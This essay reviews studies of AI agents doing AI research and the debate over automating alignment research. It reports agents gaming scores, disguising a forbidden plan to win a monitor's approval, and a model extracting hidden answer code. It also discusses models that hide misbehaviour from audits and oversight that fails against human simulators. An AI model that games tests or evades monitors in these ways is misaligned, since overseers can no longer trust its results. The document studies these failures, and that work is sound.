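Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, which one described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating.

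The figure includes only detected cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases, so it may overlook the same things as the agents. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Cheating on even a few per cent of tasks can make a measurement almost meaningless if those tasks are the hardest ones. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task,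 it extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer.

| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post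 before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

METR found the open cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that OpenAI would have noticed worse behaviour too. A later model that misbehaved much less could be more worrying, since it might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. Suppose a well-behaved model passes an audit 99 per cent of the time, and a badly behaved one that recognises audits passes 98 per cent of the time. If the chance that a model is well behaved was 50 per cent before the audit, a pass raises it to only 50.3 per cent. METR argues that outside testers cannot distinguish the two kinds of model before release without deep access to the company's internal systems.

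### When the people who asked the question judge the answer

Much research has no numerical score that an agent can try to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two questions from unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a certain type of model has changed in character. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing for experiments, to produce a publishable paper on each question. A researcher who had co-written the original paper on that question then reviewed the agents' paper.

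Both reviewers rejected the papers they read, giving the one on personas a 2 and the one on changing data a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the programming and run hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers thought their first ideas were sensible. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. In the study of changing data, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no usable signal existed. The reviewer called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proving a general claim from examples.

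The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, an agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues point out that these results do not show the AI reviewers could recognise good research, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

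The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol and different software to repeat the question about changing data, and most of the same problems appeared.

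Chen's agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and succeeded. The most important difference between the projects was probably that Chen's agents received a score after each attempt, while Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves whether an experiment was large enough and whether a poor result meant that the idea was wrong. Kirgis's agents did not cheat in any significant way. Their papers reported failures honestly but could still draw the wrong conclusion, which the reviewers could see because they had spent months on the same question. No reviewer will have that experience with work that goes beyond what any human has done.

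### Research checked by experiment and research checked by argument

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They evaluate "number-go-up" research, such as Chen's, by checking whether a measurement has improved. They evaluate "normal science" by designing experiments, interpreting the results and testing new predictions, or by checking the mathematics. With "conceptual research", they can do little more than think and argue. His examples are philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political debates, where people have a poor record of reaching agreement.

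Whether research is labeled "conceptual" depends on how people check it, not on how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because it made predictions that astronomers could test. Alignment research includes both kinds. Researchers can test whether a training method makes a model cheat less, but they can't yet run an experiment to find out whether they have overlooked a way a more capable system could go wrong, or whether a plan for building one safely is sound. Carlsmith lists the work on eliciting latent knowledge as conceptual.

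He is fairly optimistic about delegating the experimental part, because people have a good record of judging such work in other sciences, and experiments on AI models are fast. He expects the conceptual part to be harder, but thinks AI systems that are good at experiments could help people learn to delegate it. These systems could run huge numbers of tests of debate and other forms of oversight on questions with known answers, or plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them.

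Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging work and judging the process that produced it. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few people could invent such a story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence coming from a superintelligence. If people cannot judge an AI system's conceptual work directly, they can study how the system behaves elsewhere. For example, they could train it on problems of difficulty 1, check its answers at difficulty 2, and use the results to predict its performance at difficulty 3, where they cannot check its answers.

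Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped to propose debate, are more pessimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that AI systems could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that the next system is safe, even if none of them was trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people miss. AI systems also make mistakes that a human would not think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

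They also worry about how people combine results. Suppose that ten papers each double the odds that a new system is safe, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1 per cent chance that the system is dangerous. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, that there is a 20 per cent chance the theory is wrong, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The chance that the system is dangerous is then

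0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%,

or about a hundred times higher, although each paper may be correct given its assumptions. Papers by copies of one AI system are especially likely to share assumptions of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues think that debate and similar methods do not yet deal with the problem, because they break a question into parts without a good way to put uncertain, connected answers back together.

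In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Physicists long believed that an ether carried light waves, and gave it up after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot count on this, because releasing a dangerous system may be what exposes the mistake. Carlsmith similarly argues that developers can try again if a flawed idea ruins an attempt to make a system more capable, but may not get another chance after a flawed safety argument.

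The two sides agree on a good deal. Carlsmith accepts that a case for a system's safety is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. In a later comment, Carlsmith agreed that what ultimately matters is how easy work is to verify. The dispute is partly about whether experimental work can be separated from hard judgements. Bowkis and colleagues say it cannot, because even in a routine test somebody must decide which behaviours to look for and what a result implies about a more capable system.

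They also disagree about how much success on checkable problems shows about uncheckable ones. Carlsmith's method of moving up through levels of difficulty should work if a system gets worse gradually, because people would see its answers getting worse at difficulty 2. The method would not reveal a human simulator, which answers perfectly until people can no longer tell what is happening, and then goes wrong. Carlsmith says the method fails for systems that deliberately mislead their testers, but a human simulator can defeat it without trying to mislead anyone, just by continuing to do what its training rewarded.

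Bowkis and colleagues, who do not rule out delegating this research, propose having an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers to see whether reviewers, aided by other AI systems, can find them. The experimenters would know where the errors were, so they could measure how well a review process works before anyone relied on it. The result would apply to errors like the ones the system planted, and someone would still have to judge whether the mistakes in real research were similar.
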